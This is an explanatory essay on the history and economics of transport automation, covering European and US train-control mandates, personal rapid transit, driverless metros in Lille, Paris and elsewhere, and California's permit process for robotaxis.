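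The technology seems to work. On the busy Swiss line between Mattstetten and Rothrist, ERTMS allowed trains to run 110 seconds apart at up to 200 kilometres an hour, and it helped cut the journey between Zurich and Bern from 70 minutes to under an hour. By 2017, 59 percent of the world's investment in ERTMS lines was outside Europe. Most of those projects were in a single country, had no old signals to replace and involved one railway company. The system's spread under these simpler arrangements is good evidence that its slow progress in the EU is partly institutional. It is also partly economic, because a railway with no signals gains much more than one that has to scrap a working system. ERA hopes that a few cross-border lines running on compatible ERTMS alone could start a "positive domino effect".

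### A mandate with a date

In the United States, Congress ordered railways to install automatic train control, and they eventually installed it on every line the law covered. On 12 September 2008 a commuter train whose driver had been sending text messages passed a red signal at Chatsworth in Los Angeles and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Accident investigators had been asking for decades for systems that could stop a train automatically, and within five weeks of the crash Congress and President Bush made them compulsory.

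The Rail Safety Improvement Act of 2008 gave railways until the end of 2015 to install positive train control on main lines that carried passengers or the most toxic chemicals. The system had to prevent four kinds of accident:

- collisions between trains
- derailments caused by speeding
- trains entering a section where people were working on the track
- trains running through a switch left in the wrong position.

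Congress specified what the equipment had to do and left the design to the railways. It also required the equipment on each railway's trains to work on any other railway's lines that those trains used. The big freight railways agreed on a largely common design. Amtrak, the national passenger company, kept its own design on the line between Washington and Boston, so a freight locomotive that runs on that line as well as the freight railways' lines needs equipment for both designs.

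The railways missed the deadline. They had to develop software that did not exist in 2008, find radio frequencies and put up thousands of masts. In 2013 the Federal Communications Commission held up many of the masts while it reviewed their effect on historic and tribal sites. By the autumn of 2015 most railways were far from ready. They warned that they would stop carrying passengers and some chemicals in the new year rather than break the law, and Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018. Railways that had installed the equipment and met other conditions could get up to two more years. Before the work was finished, speeding trains derailed in Philadelphia in 2015 and at DuPont, Washington, in 2017, killing 11 people in total. Investigators concluded that positive train control would have prevented both accidents.

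On 29 December 2020 the Federal Railroad Administration announced that positive train control was running on all 57,536 miles (about 93,000 kilometres) of line that required it, five years after the original deadline. American railways had equipped these lines in 12 years. By the end of 2024 European railways had equipped less than a seventh of that length with ERTMS, although the first European law dated from 1996.

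The Americans had an easier job because they could lay the new equipment over their existing signals instead of replacing them. The big freight companies also own their tracks and most of their locomotives, so the company that paid for the track equipment also owned the trains that used it. The federal government could fine a railway that missed the final date. The threat to stop services had shown that companies took the law seriously, but it had also shown them that Congress would move a deadline if enough of them missed it together.

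The mandate was much less successful as an investment. In 2010 the Federal Railroad Administration estimated that the system would cost $9.5 billion to $13.2 billion over 20 years and bring safety benefits of $440 million to $674 million, or about one dollar in benefits for every 20 spent. The large freight railways say they spent about $11.5 billion. The estimate excluded any gains from running trains more efficiently, which railways and regulators disputed, but those gains would have had to be enormous to close the gap. On these figures, no railway had a commercial reason to adopt the system, so a voluntary standard would probably have failed.

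## Were the cancelled systems worth building?

Congress made American railways install train control although officials expected it to return about one dollar for every 20 spent. Governments cancel other projects for being poor value, and the designers tend to blame procurement rules or politics instead. Many transport engineers think this happened with personal rapid transit (PRT). They argue that small cars could never carry enough people to pay for the guideways, and that officials were right to refuse to build them.

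### How many people small cars can carry

Engineers call the traditional stopping rule, which assumes that the vehicle ahead could stop dead, the brick-wall rule. Under this rule, the distance from the nose of one vehicle to the nose of the next must cover the rear vehicle's travel before its brakes act, its braking distance and one vehicle length. Dividing that distance by the speed gives the minimum headway:

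headway = t + v/2a + L/v

Here t is the reaction time, v the speed, a the braking rate and L the vehicle's length. For a three-metre car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), with a half-second reaction time and braking at 2.5 metres per second per second:

headway = 0.5 + 2.8 + 0.2 = 3.5 seconds

The table compares this with the headways PRT's designers wanted and with a metro line, assuming 1.5 people per car and 600 per train.

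| | Headway | Vehicles per hour | People per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRT under the brick-wall rule | 3.5 seconds | 1,030 | 1,550 |
| PRT at one second | 1 second | 3,600 | 5,400 |
| PRT at half a second | 0.5 seconds | 7,200 | 10,800 |
| Metro | 2 minutes | 30 trains | 18,000 |

A real PRT line would carry fewer people, because some cars have to travel empty to reach waiting passengers. If 40 percent of the cars are empty, as Raytheon assumed for PRT 2000, a line that obeys the rule carries about 930 people an hour. Running the cars more slowly barely helps, because with these brakes the shortest possible headway is about two seconds, reached only at 14 km/h.

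When cars run half a second apart at 50 km/h, the gap between them is less than four metres. A car with a half-second reaction time travels seven metres before it starts to brake, so if the car ahead stopped dead, the car behind would hit it at full speed. Headways this short are possible only under a weaker safety rule. If regulators assumed that the car ahead never brakes harder than the car behind, the two braking distances would cancel and the minimum headway would fall to 0.7 seconds. In 1975 the Office of Technology Assessment wrote in *Major Problems in Automated Guideway Transit* that cars at such headways might sometimes collide. It could not say whether passengers in crashworthy cars would be safer or less safe than on ordinary transit.

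PRT's supporters reply that nothing on a guideway stops dead, and that motorists follow one another much more closely than the rule allows. The most careful examination of this reply is Paige's *Automated Transit Network Feasibility Evaluation* (2012), an Aerospace Corporation study for the city of San José, California. "Automated transit network" was the city's name for PRT and similar systems. Paige assumed a speed of 24 miles an hour (39 km/h) and emergency brakes more than twice as strong as those in the calculation above. Under the brick-wall rule, the cars could then run 1.8 seconds apart. If the car ahead skidded to a stop instead of stopping dead, 1.1 seconds would be enough.

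Paige accepted that the rule is physically unrealistic, but found that relaxing it gains little unless engineers can be sure how suddenly a faulty car might stop. If they space the cars for a skid, and a car instead jams and stops four times as abruptly, the car behind hits it at about 16 miles an hour. Leaving enough room for such a jam makes the gap only about seven feet (two metres) shorter than under the brick-wall rule. Cars on the systems in use in 2012 typically ran about six seconds apart, so the rule was not yet what limited them.

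Some critics have understated the capacity. Light Rail Now, a group that campaigns for light rail, argued in 2004 that a car travelling at 40 miles an hour needs eight seconds to stop, doubled this for safety, and arrived at 340 people an hour. But a car moving at full speed covers its braking distance in half the time it takes to stop, so the calculation should have started from four seconds. The group added a corrected version, which still doubles the time for safety and gives about 540 people an hour.

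### Vuchic's dilemma

Vukan Vuchic, a professor of transport engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, thought that PRT had no market. In *Personal Rapid Transit: An Unrealistic System* (1996) he argued that very small vehicles and expensive guideways do not belong together. City centres have enough travellers to justify a guideway but too many for small cars to carry, while suburbs, where small cars would suit the traffic, have too few travellers to pay for one.

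J. Edward Anderson, who designed the PRT system that Raytheon adapted for Chicago, replied that conventional transit needs big vehicles only to spread drivers' wages over many passengers and to make up for stopping on the main line. Automation and off-line stations remove both reasons. Anderson added that rail vehicles average less than 20 percent full over a day, while PRT cars would run mainly when somebody wanted one. He also cited a study at Seattle-Tacoma airport that found PRT cheaper per passenger-mile than the best conventional people mover, even after the analysts quadrupled its estimated cost.

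In a second article, *Personal Rapid Transit Works in Simulation Only*, Vuchic answered that large vehicles are cheaper per passenger for reasons unrelated to wages. Airlines fly 400 people across the country in one jumbo jet rather than 30 small planes. He added that if a commuter train in Chicago let off 75 people who wanted PRT, they would need about 40 cars, which would take much longer to board than one light rail vehicle. Raytheon's car weighed about 500 kilograms per seat, more than most transit vehicles, so the light, cheap vehicle that Anderson's case depended on did not yet exist.

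Vuchic's claim about suburbs is easy to check. PRT's designers proposed guideways a quarter to half a mile apart, and a grid with half-mile spacing needs four miles of guideway per square mile. At Raytheon's final estimate for Rosemont, $35 million a mile, that comes to $140 million per square mile, or about $47,000 per resident in a suburb with 3,000 people per square mile. Even at $10 million a mile, the lowest price Chicago's authority had hoped to pay, it would be about $13,000 per resident. Neither figure includes operating costs.

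Vuchic's claim about city centres is weaker, because it depends on the headway that regulators allow and on how travellers spread out over a network. Adding a second parallel guideway doubles capacity, but it also doubles the cost and the amount of track above the streets.

Light Rail Now and Vuchic both favour rail, but opponents of rail have reached a similar conclusion. *Personal Rapid Transit Will Never Happen* (Steins, 2003) reports that Randal O'Toole, a critic of rail subsidies, argued that cars already do what PRT is meant to do and that a parallel network would cost too much.

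### Tracks above the street

PRT guideways would be slimmer than those of larger systems, but there would be many more of them, and some would have to run through residential streets to give door-to-door service. The Office of Technology Assessment expected residents to object. Stations would also need lifts for disabled passengers and a siding for stopping cars. Light Rail Now added that fire departments increasingly demand walkways along elevated tracks for evacuating passengers, and that some lines might need trays to catch falling ice or grease. These additions would each make the structure bulkier than the thin beam in the promotional drawings.

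Anderson acknowledged that the guideway's appearance needed careful attention, but said he had found many cases, which he did not name, where people enthusiastically accepted a small one once they understood the service. People who welcome a drawing may still object when a route passes their own windows. No city has built an extensive PRT network, so nobody knows how much opposition one would meet, but a planner would be unwise to assume it would be slight.

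### San José does the sums

San José's study is the best evidence on what PRT would cost at a suitable site. The city wanted to link its airport terminals to nearby railway stations with 6.4 miles of guideway and ten stations. Hans Larsen, the city's transport director, summarised the results for councillors in *Automated Transit Network Feasibility Study* (2012). The engineering firm Arup estimated that the PRT network would cost $758 million and a conventional people mover $967 million.

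The PRT network's estimate included a 134 percent contingency for unknown risks, while the people mover's included only 40 percent. Without these contingencies, the estimates are about $324 million for PRT and $691 million for the people mover. PRT could therefore have gone far over its basic estimate and still cost less than the people mover.

Capacity was the weak point. Larsen warned that a real network might carry less than half of what the simple headway formula suggests, because cars have to merge, wait for gaps and travel empty. The Aerospace Corporation found that, in stations with angled berths like angled parking spaces, the benefit of adding berths levelled off after five to eight, and adding more sometimes reduced the flow. Suppliers had said that such stations could handle any crowd with enough berths. The corporation designed a way round the problem for the busiest link, between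 a terminal and the car rental centre, but nobody had tested it.

Larsen recommended that the city postpone the project because the technical and regulatory risks were too high and California had no established process for certifying such a system. The airport was also short of money, and the urban railway that the line would connect to was at least a decade away. Paige thought PRT had lacked a city prepared to be a serious customer, not technology or money. The city had commissioned the study, which may partly explain the praise for San José, but Paige also wrote that no city could manage or underwrite risks this large alone.

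The idea of an automated network has survived in San José. The city says a further study by Arup in 2017 found that such a network could match or beat recent people movers on capital cost-effectiveness. In 2023 the city chose a consortium to plan a link to the airport. A year later the consultants L&B (2024) called the consortium's vehicle technology unproven and riskier than a conventional people mover, and in March 2025 the airport's commission asked for more work on ridership, technology and the route before the project proceeded.

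### The cities that turned down free money

By then UMTA, the federal transit agency, had run a much larger test of whether cities would benefit from automated transit. In 1976 its Downtown People Mover programme removed most of the obstacles that manufacturers had complained about. The programme offered cities about four-fifths of the cost of a short automated line. It accepted only systems that already worked elsewhere, such as airport shuttles, and exempted projects from UMTA's usual requirement to show that they were more cost-effective than the alternatives.

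Thirty-eight urban areas applied to the programme. In December 1976 UMTA chose Cleveland, Houston, Los Angeles and St Paul, at an expected federal cost of $220 million, and allowed Baltimore, Detroit and Miami to build lines with grants they already had. Congress later told UMTA to consider Baltimore, Indianapolis, Jacksonville and St Louis. UMTA then added Norfolk, the only one of the 11 finalists not yet in the programme.

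All four cities first chosen later withdrew. In Cleveland, Dennis Kucinich became mayor in 1977 and gave back a $41 million grant, which the head of UMTA said no city had ever done. According to Cleveland Historical's *The Downtown People Mover*, Kucinich expected the line to exceed its budget and harm the existing transit system. The city's planning director had found that the line conflicted with the needs of 87 percent of bus riders, and a local academic feared that running it 15 feet above the street would separate affluent white passengers from poorer Black shoppers below.

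Houston withdrew in 1979 after its transit authority concluded that reserved bus lanes would be more cost-effective. St Paul's voters rejected their line. Los Angeles also dropped out, after a study found that the people mover would need three times as much additional capital as a bus-only plan and cost 14 percent more to run.

By 1980 the expected federal cost had tripled, to $675 million for nine projects. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined the programme that year in *Better Justifications Needed For Automated People Mover Demonstration Projects*. The auditors complained that UMTA could not explain what it would learn from all the projects that it could not learn from fewer. One official told them that three to five would be enough. UMTA also planned to compare the people movers with other transit only after building them.

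The figures available in 1980 already counted against the programme. UMTA's own research suggested that automated lines beat buses on cost where they carried more than 20 million passengers a year, and its manager for the subject thought they were unlikely to beat buses below 5 million. Only one of the nine projects had a forecast of 20 million. In Miami the people mover would cost $84 million to build, compared with $12 million for a bus service, and would attract only 7 percent more riders at about the same running cost.

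Detroit, Miami and later Jacksonville built their lines. Planners expected 55,000 passengers a day in Detroit, but Cleveland Historical puts the actual number at about 10,000. The Public Purpose, a website critical of rail spending, puts Miami's 1995 ridership at under 13,300 a day. Both figures come to fewer than 5 million passengers a year, the level below which UMTA's manager had thought people movers would not pay.

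UMTA did have evidence in favour of automation, since existing automated systems cost only about a third as much per passenger to run and maintain as city buses. But most of those systems served airports and amusement parks, where passengers are plentiful and routes are short, and GAO objected that UMTA should have compared them with downtown shuttle buses. Automation also did not reliably save labour. In 1975 the AIRTRANS system at Dallas/Fort Worth Airport employed about 2.6 people per vehicle, compared with 1.9 for Washington's bus system.

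### Are automated lines worse than other railways?

Disappointing results in Detroit and Miami would count against automation only if conventional railways did better. In *Urban Rail Transit Projects* (1990), Don Pickrell, an economist at the US Department of Transportation, compared forecasts with results for ten American rail projects: the Detroit and Miami people movers and eight conventional ones. The table uses his original 1989 figures, as reproduced by The Public Purpose, and averages the conventional projects that had forecasts.

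| Difference from forecast | Detroit people mover | Miami people mover | Average of conventional lines | Worst conventional line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riders | −83% | −74% | −62% | −85% (Miami metro) |
| Construction cost | +50% | +58% | +44% | +83% (Washington) |
| Running cost | +47% | +84% | +83% | +205% (Atlanta) |

Another page on the same site gives the Miami people mover's construction overrun as 106 percent, so the site's cost figures need some caution. In the table, the people movers went over budget about as badly as other rail lines and did worse on ridership, though not as badly as Miami's conventional metro. Part of the Miami people mover's ridership shortfall came from the metro's, since planners had expected the people mover to carry metro passengers around the centre.

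Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large projects, found much the same in larger samples. In a 2002 study of 258 transport projects, he and his colleagues found that costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 45 percent for rail, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads. In a 2005 study, they found that rail projects carried about half the forecast number of passengers. An overrun of 50 percent is therefore normal for a railway, but Morgantown's was abnormally large.

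These base rates have critics. Simon's *Let's Make Forecast and Actual Comparisons Fair* recounts that the American Public Transit Association questioned the motives behind Pickrell's report. Litman's *Positive Reports on New Transit System Performance* (2013) argues that both Pickrell and Flyvbjerg relied on old projects and that newer lines have done better. Even if newer lines have done better, the old base rates are the right ones for judging the automated systems of the 1970s and 1980s, because those were old projects too.

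Pickrell's *A Desire Named Streetcar* (1992) showed that mistakes about population, fares or service explained less than half of the shortfall in riders in every city but Buffalo. He thought that local officials exaggerated their forecasts to win federal money, since federal taxpayers bore most of the risk. In one city, the yearly cost, including construction, was $51 million for a busway and $91 million for a metro in a tunnel. Under federal subsidy rules, the city would have paid $40 million for the busway and $46 million for the metro. Choosing the metro would have added $40 million to the total yearly cost but only $6 million to the city's share.

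Being a poor investment may not fully explain why PRT ended. The federal government paid for conventional rail lines, so American cities built some that were also poor investments. UMTA would not pay for PRT, so a city had to judge it at close to its full price. Cities may have been right to reject PRT, but they might well have accepted it under the rules that applied to rail.

### Which refusals were sound

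Refusing to build a citywide PRT network in 1974 was sensible. The Aerospace Corporation's plan for Los Angeles and the federal high-capacity programme both depended on very short headways that no transit regulator had approved. Without them, the guideways would have had about a seventh of the capacity. Ending the research is harder to defend, because tests of emergency brakes and crashworthy cars would have cost little and might have shown whether the short headways were safe.

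Rejecting PRT 2000 at its final price was also sound. Raytheon was asking $124 million for a line that would have carried fewer than 1,000 people an hour at the demonstrated headways. The first-buyer problem and the growth in the car's size help to explain why the price was so high.

UMTA's badly designed purchasing rules kept the simple shuttles out of American cities, but this probably saved public money. When UMTA finally paid for shuttles in city centres, most of the cities it chose backed out, and the lines in Detroit and Miami were largely empty.

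The capacity argument does not apply to the Cabinentaxi line in Hamburg, whose 12-person vehicles could have offered more than 11,000 seats an hour even under the brick-wall rule. It is unknown whether enough people would have used it. Poor value also does not explain why PRT has made so little progress at places like San José's airport, where traffic is modest on most links and estimates favour PRT over a conventional people mover. The lack of a certification process and a first buyer is a better explanation.

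Vuchic objected to small vehicles. He thought automated lines with larger ones would be more efficient than PRT on busy routes, and his argument is not a case against running full-sized metro trains without drivers.

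## Why automated metros were built

At the end of 2023, 60 cities had at least one metro line that ran with no staff aboard, up from 13 in 2000, according to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) by UITP, the international association of public transport. The total length of these lines grew from 205 to 2,279 kilometres over the same period, reaching 11 percent of the world's metro length. Riyadh has since opened six driverless lines with 176 kilometres of track, according to Gulf News' *World's top 15 longest driverless Metros* (2025).

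The total depends on what counts as a metro. Rolling Stock World's *Length of driverless metro lines can more than double by 2030* cites a study by UITP and the consultants Roland Berger that found only 1,686 kilometres in the same year. UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020) counted 1,026 kilometres in 2018 and predicted that the figure would triple by 2023, but it roughly doubled. Still, these lines had to get past ministries, councils and elections just as PRT did, so they are the obvious comparison group.

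### Lille's contract

Matra's VAL began as a link between Lille's railway station and Villeneuve-d'Ascq, a new town to the east. Villeneuve d'Ascq (2020), a booklet by the town's archivists, praises the result but also describes the quarrels openly. The planners wanted small trains every minute at rush hour and every five minutes at quiet times. They concluded that human drivers could not safely keep to this schedule, so the trains had to drive themselves.

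In 1971 Robert Gabillard, a physicist at the University of Lille, patented an automated system in which vehicles run in a fixed order on their own closed line. The fixed order rules out separating at junctions and regrouping, as Aramis's cars had to do. Matra won an international competition to build the system that year, and by 1975 two full-sized prototypes had covered 30,000 kilometres on a test track. The Paris metro already used rubber tyres, and the archivists say that no single component was revolutionary.

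The buyer was the urban community, a joint council for Lille and its suburbs. Its president, Arthur Notebart, defended the project from 1971 until the opening. In 1977 Matra contracted to supply 38 trains and to run and maintain the line for five years. Sales guarantees for manufacturers had not addressed the fear that new trains would prove unreliable in service. Under this contract, if that happened, Matra would have to keep the trains it had designed running, and the council would not face the problem alone.

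The project had several of the troubles that critics blame for the failure of other projects. Its estimated cost rose from 230 million to 875 million francs, nearly as steep an increase as Morgantown's, although Notebart was by then planning a metro for the whole conurbation. Residents of one district collected 1,800 signatures against a viaduct that would have passed close to their windows, and the council put the line in an open cutting there. In the suburb of Mons-en-Barœul, where the viaduct would have stood 12 metres from tower blocks, planners moved the route. Opponents predicted that the trains would often run empty.

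The Lille line opened in 1983, and within a year daily ridership had risen from 35,200 to more than 50,000, above the forecasts. About 30 percent of trips were by people who had not used public transport before. The city is now replacing its oldest trains but keeping the system, and Urban Transport Magazine's *Lille orders automated metros from Alstom and Siemens* reports that the city wants to run trains 66 seconds apart.

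### The same trains in different cities

Vancouver's SkyTrain opened in December 1985, a few months before the city hosted a world's fair. The fair gave the provincial government a deadline as firm as the one that had hurt Morgantown, but the supplier, Ontario's Urban Transportation Development Corporation, had already tested the trains on its own track. Much of the first line used an old tram corridor and an existing railway tunnel under the city centre, which saved money and avoided many arguments about the route. Vancouver has extended the system several times, and UITP ranks it among the ten longest automated networks in the world.

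The corporation sold the same technology to Toronto, which kept an operator aboard every train, and to Detroit, which used it for a largely empty downtown people mover. VAL also had mixed results. Toulouse, Rennes, Taipei and Turin bought it. Jacksonville, Florida, bought it for a people mover but later gave it up. Bordeaux, Nantes, Nice, Strasbourg and Rouen considered it but chose trams.

These pairs are useful because each compares the same supplier and technology in different cities. Vancouver and Lille ran the trains on routes that many people needed to travel. Detroit ran them around a short loop in a city centre where most people could walk or take a bus.

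### Line 14 and Sydney

Paris opened line 14, a full-sized driverless metro line, in October 1998. The government had approved it in the late 1980s to relieve the crowded RER A, a regional railway through the centre of the city. Dunant (2008), who writes as the line's director in *Les vertus silencieuses du management de la ligne 14*, recalls that when it opened, *Le Monde* in effect called it a very pretty metro built for nothing. Ten years later it carried 450,000 passengers a day and had the busiest stretch between two stations on the Paris metro.

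Dunant also explains why automation is cheap on a new line. Tunnels and stations cost about ten times as much as the trains, and the trains cost about ten times as much as the automation and signalling. On those ratios, the control system makes up only about 1 percent of the bill:

1 ÷ (100 + 10 + 1) ≈ 0.9 percent

Any busy new line needs some signalling anyway, so the extra cost of running without drivers is even smaller. PRT's designers could never argue this, because their automation came with new kinds of vehicles and stations, and guideways all over the city.

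Sydney opened its first driverless line in 2019 and extended it under the harbour in 2024. The government has hired a single consortium of a builder, a train supplier, a financier and an operator for the next one, a 23-kilometre line to a new airport in the west of the city. The operator, RATP Dev, is the international arm of the company that runs the Paris metro. It is already advising on the design and will run and maintain the line for 15 years, according to RATP's *Vous faciliter la ville avec le métro automatique* (2026). Lille's contract with Matra was an early version of this arrangement.

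Four things therefore set these lines apart from the PRT programmes. One body was responsible for the track, the trains and the service. Passengers already knew what a metro was, and planners could estimate who would use it, although critics often doubted the estimates. Engineers removed the driver but kept most other parts of a conventional metro. The lines were new, so they had no existing drivers.

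### How Paris converted lines that had drivers

The last advantage disappears when a city automates an existing line, and drivers are not always the only ones who resist. In 1952 Paris engineers began testing automatic driving on a short shuttle track, but the trials stopped after four years. Foot (1988), in *Automatisation du métro et qualité de service*, attributes this to the department in charge of trains, whose engineers owed their status to the skill of driving. The department preferred rubber tyres, which made trains faster and did not require it to reorganise. Foot infers this motive from which experiments survived, so it is plausible but unproven. By 1979 trains on 90 percent of the network could drive themselves, but they still carried staff, and the first line without staff aboard did not open until 1998.

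For line 14, RATP recruited drivers from other lines and promoted them to supervisors, who took turns working in the control room and in the stations. During the trials, Matra's engineers struggled to keep the trains running smoothly, and Dunant says the former drivers solved most of the problems within days.

Line 1 was harder, because about 300 people drove its trains and the automatic line would need only about 60 supervisors. Martinet, an RATP manager, said in the presentation *La automatización de la línea 1 del Metro de París* (2006), a year before the heavy works began, that the company had held more than 160 meetings with 2,500 employees. The conversion eventually took three formal agreements with the staff and two amendments. Île-de-France Mobilités' *Comité ligne 1* (2012), a progress report to the regional transport authority, reports that 95 percent of the line's drivers had only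 recently qualified for it. They moved to other lines as the automatic trains arrived.

| | Line 1 | Line 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy works began | 2007 | 2016 |
| First automatic trains with passengers | November 2011 | September 2022 |
| Fully automatic | December 2012 | December 2023 |
| Reported cost | €474 million for 49 trains, and about €160 million for infrastructure | About €480 million |

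The costs for line 1 come from EMTA's *RATP and ALSTOM sign a €474 million for the supply of metro* (2005), so they are contract and budget figures from before the work began. The regional authority paid the whole cost of line 4, according to RATP's *La ligne 4 automatisée entre dans une nouvelle ère* (2024). Line 4 received some automatic trains from line 14, so it may have cost less than a similar project would in another city.

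Neither conversion caused a major interruption, as RATP stresses, but passengers on line 1 noticed the change. In November 2011, the first month automatic trains shared the track with driven ones, the line ran 79 percent of its peak trains, compared with about 92 percent in earlier years. By the end of January it was back to about 91 percent.

Paris could make these agreements partly because RATP was growing. Dunant pointed out that the company had already abolished the jobs of bus conductors, ticket punchers and train guards, while its workforce grew from about 30,000 to 45,000. Line 1 needed new signalling anyway. The regional authority plans to automate line 13 by 2035 and has named lines 7 and 8 as later candidates.

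Automation largely moved the power to stop the trains from the drivers to a smaller group of staff. If half the drivers on an ordinary line strike, about half the trains run. On line 14, three people per shift can run the full service, so a partial strike does not reduce it, but the line would stop if nearly all of the 45 or so supervisors struck at once.

### London's sums

During the pandemic, the government made work on driverless trains a condition of emergency funding for Transport for London (TfL), which runs the Underground. *The canard of 'driverless' tube trains* (Recliner, 2021), a forum post, quotes the terms, which required TfL to make progress towards converting at least one line, with an attendant still on each train, if there was a viable business case.

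TfL's own analysis had already weakened the case for converting the whole Underground to trains without staff. Transport Network's *Driverless London Underground offers 'poor value for money'* reports from a leaked document that the conversion would cost more than £7 billion. Savings and extra fares would recover only about a fifth of that, leaving a net cost of £5.6 billion. The document did find reasonable value in driverless trains as part of a wider line upgrade.

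London's tunnels are a large part of the reason it has not converted Tube lines to driverless trains. According to Verdict, they are narrow single tubes with no evacuation walkway, and the height of the platforms and their distance from the trains vary between stations. Paris's line 1 is shallow, with both tracks in one tunnel and platforms at much the same level. TfL sent a team to Paris to ask about the conversions there. Enfield Dispatch's *Driverless tube trains ruled out by City Hall* reports that the French said they could not have justified a conversion on the terms ministers were proposing for London.

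London also already has much of the benefit of automation. The study in *Driverless Trains on London Underground* (2020), from LURS, a society of Underground enthusiasts, found that upgraded lines gain mainly from trains that drive themselves with a driver still in the cab. Removing the driver adds little, and would lose money even on the Waterloo & City line, which has only four platforms and five trains.

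TfL abandoned its investigation into driverless trains in 2024 (Time Out, *TfL has officially axed plans for driverless tube trains in London*, 2024). That December the mayor put the cost at £4.4 billion for the Bakerloo line, £4.9 billion for the Piccadilly line and £10 billion for the Central line, according to a post on a passengers' forum (TaplowGreen, *The cost of driverless tube trains*, 2025). These three lines would cost far more than TfL's earlier estimate for the whole network, probably because the new figures include trains and signalling that the lines will need anyway. The figures therefore exaggerate the cost of removing the driver. The Piccadilly line's new trains can be converted to driverless operation, so a later government could reopen the question.

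Aslef, the drivers' union, called the plan a "politically-driven fantasy", The Independent reported, and cited TfL's leaked figures in support. TfL had its own reasons to resist a policy that ministers had imposed on it, and the prospect of strikes probably discouraged support too. But the tunnels alone make the case for the plan weak, so London is poor evidence that unions block automation.

### New York's second worker

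Most New York subway trains carry both a driver and a conductor, who works the doors, while most metros elsewhere use one person or none. In 2005 the transport authority tried running some trains with a single worker on the L line, where computers can drive the trains. An arbitrator ruled that this broke the authority's contract with the Transport Workers Union. In 2025 the state legislature passed a bill that would have required a conductor on most trains, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in December, so crew size remains a matter for bargaining.

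The union argues that a second worker makes trains safer, especially in an evacuation. The contract explains New York's two-person crews better than high capital costs do, because running a train with one person takes much less new equipment than running it with none. Capital costs are a stronger explanation for London's drivers.

### How much the institutions explain

Having one owner and no drivers to displace cannot have been enough for success, because the people movers in Detroit and Jacksonville had both. UITP's figures support the same conclusion on a larger scale. Driverless lines made up 6 percent of the world's 10,922 kilometres of metro in 2013, or about 655 kilometres. Over the next ten years they grew by about 1,600 kilometres, while all metros grew by about 9,500:

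1,600 ÷ 9,500 ≈ 17 percent

About five-sixths of the metro track added in that decade therefore still had staff on the trains, although most of it was new and had no existing drivers to object. If Dunant is right that automation costs so little on a new line, many builders passed up a good investment. Wages may be part of the reason, since mainland China built most of the new track and would have saved less than Paris by running trains without drivers.

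The savings may also be smaller than promoters suggest. In December 1985, two years after construction had begun, Lyon's transport authority decided to run its line D without drivers. Foot argued that officials had compared only running costs, which made drivers look like the only expense they could cut. He thought the project would have looked too expensive if they had included loan repayments. Line D has run without drivers since 1992, which shows that the technology was ready but not that it saved money overall.

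VAL and Aramis come closest to a controlled comparison because Matra developed both in the same country and decade. VAL had one determined buyer in Lille, while Aramis had four partners who wanted different things, which suggests an institutional explanation for their different outcomes. But Lille also had no metro and needed to connect a new town, while Aramis would have run along a disused railway in a city that already had many metro lines. VAL was also a much easier problem because its trains ran in a fixed order on a single line.

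Line 14 of the Paris metro helps to separate these explanations. After Aramis ended, two of its partners, the public operator RATP and the private supplier Matra, built the line together, with automation that drew on VAL. The same state was still behind them, but this time they were building an ordinary metro on a route where the existing trains were already full, and the main novelty was running without drivers.

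## Robotaxis: deployment by permit

Robotaxi companies kept the car and removed the driver, as the builders of line 14 had done with the metro. The largest, Waymo, belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. It completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, according to data that companies must file with the state (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). By comparison, Morgantown carries about 12,000 passengers a day.

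### Streets instead of guideways

To a passenger, a robotaxi is very close to personal rapid transit (PRT). Donn Fichter, who sketched the first PRT network, put it on guideways because he thought driverless vehicles could not share the streets with other traffic. Today's companies solved the automation first, as Popular Science puts it, and use existing streets as the guideways.

Robotaxis use existing roads, which removed PRT's largest cost and most of the bodies whose consent it needed. No transit agency has to buy anything, and no residents have to accept a track outside their windows. A company can also start small. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) lists Bloomberg's estimates that Waymo had more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco in September 2026 but only dozens in Denver and San Antonio. If the Denver service does poorly, Waymo can send the cars elsewhere, whereas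 a city can't move a guideway it built in the wrong place.

Waymo dealt with the first-buyer problem with private money. It pays the extra cost of going first itself and hopes to earn it back in later cities, so no city has to volunteer to be the first buyer. Investors put in $5.6 billion in 2024 and another $16 billion in early 2026.

The companies also did not have to agree on a design, as the automated highway consortium had tried to do for the whole country. Each uses its own sensors, maps and software, because they all drive on roads whose signs and signals already follow rules for human drivers.

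### California's permits

In California, robotaxi companies need permission from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use the roads, and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses limousines and similar carriers, decides whether it may carry passengers. The steps below combine the DMV's current rules, from its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), with the CPUC's, from its *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*.

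1. The company tests its cars with a safety driver aboard. In October 2026, 26 companies had a permit for this, including Tesla.
2. After 50,000 test miles it can apply to test with nobody at the wheel. Six companies could do so in November 2026. Each permit limits the places, hours, weather and speeds. WeRide, a Chinese company, may test in San José and Santa Clara, in daytime only and at up to 50 miles an hour.
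3. After another 50,000 miles without a driver it can apply to deploy the cars commercially. It must submit a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe. Waymo, Zoox, Nuro and Mercedes-Benz have deployment permits, though Mercedes' covers a system for daytime freeway driving at up to 40 miles an hour, not a taxi service.
4. The company applies to the CPUC to carry passengers. With only a DMV testing permit it may give free rides. To charge fares it needs a DMV deployment permit, and if the cars have no driver it must also file a plan for passenger safety.

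In 2020 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) extended its existing rules for charter carriers to robotaxis instead of creating a new legal category for them. CPUC records show that San Francisco's two transport agencies asked for a rehearing that December. The commission modified its decision in 2021, but the programmes went ahead, and the city had no power to veto them.

California tells companies what evidence it wants, whereas UMTA never defined "proven hardware". The mileage requirement is a weak test, however. Waymo's fleet drove 33.3 million miles in the state in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it covers the required 50,000 miles in a little over three hours. A car could drive that far without meeting a serious hazard, so regulators have to rely mainly on the safety case.

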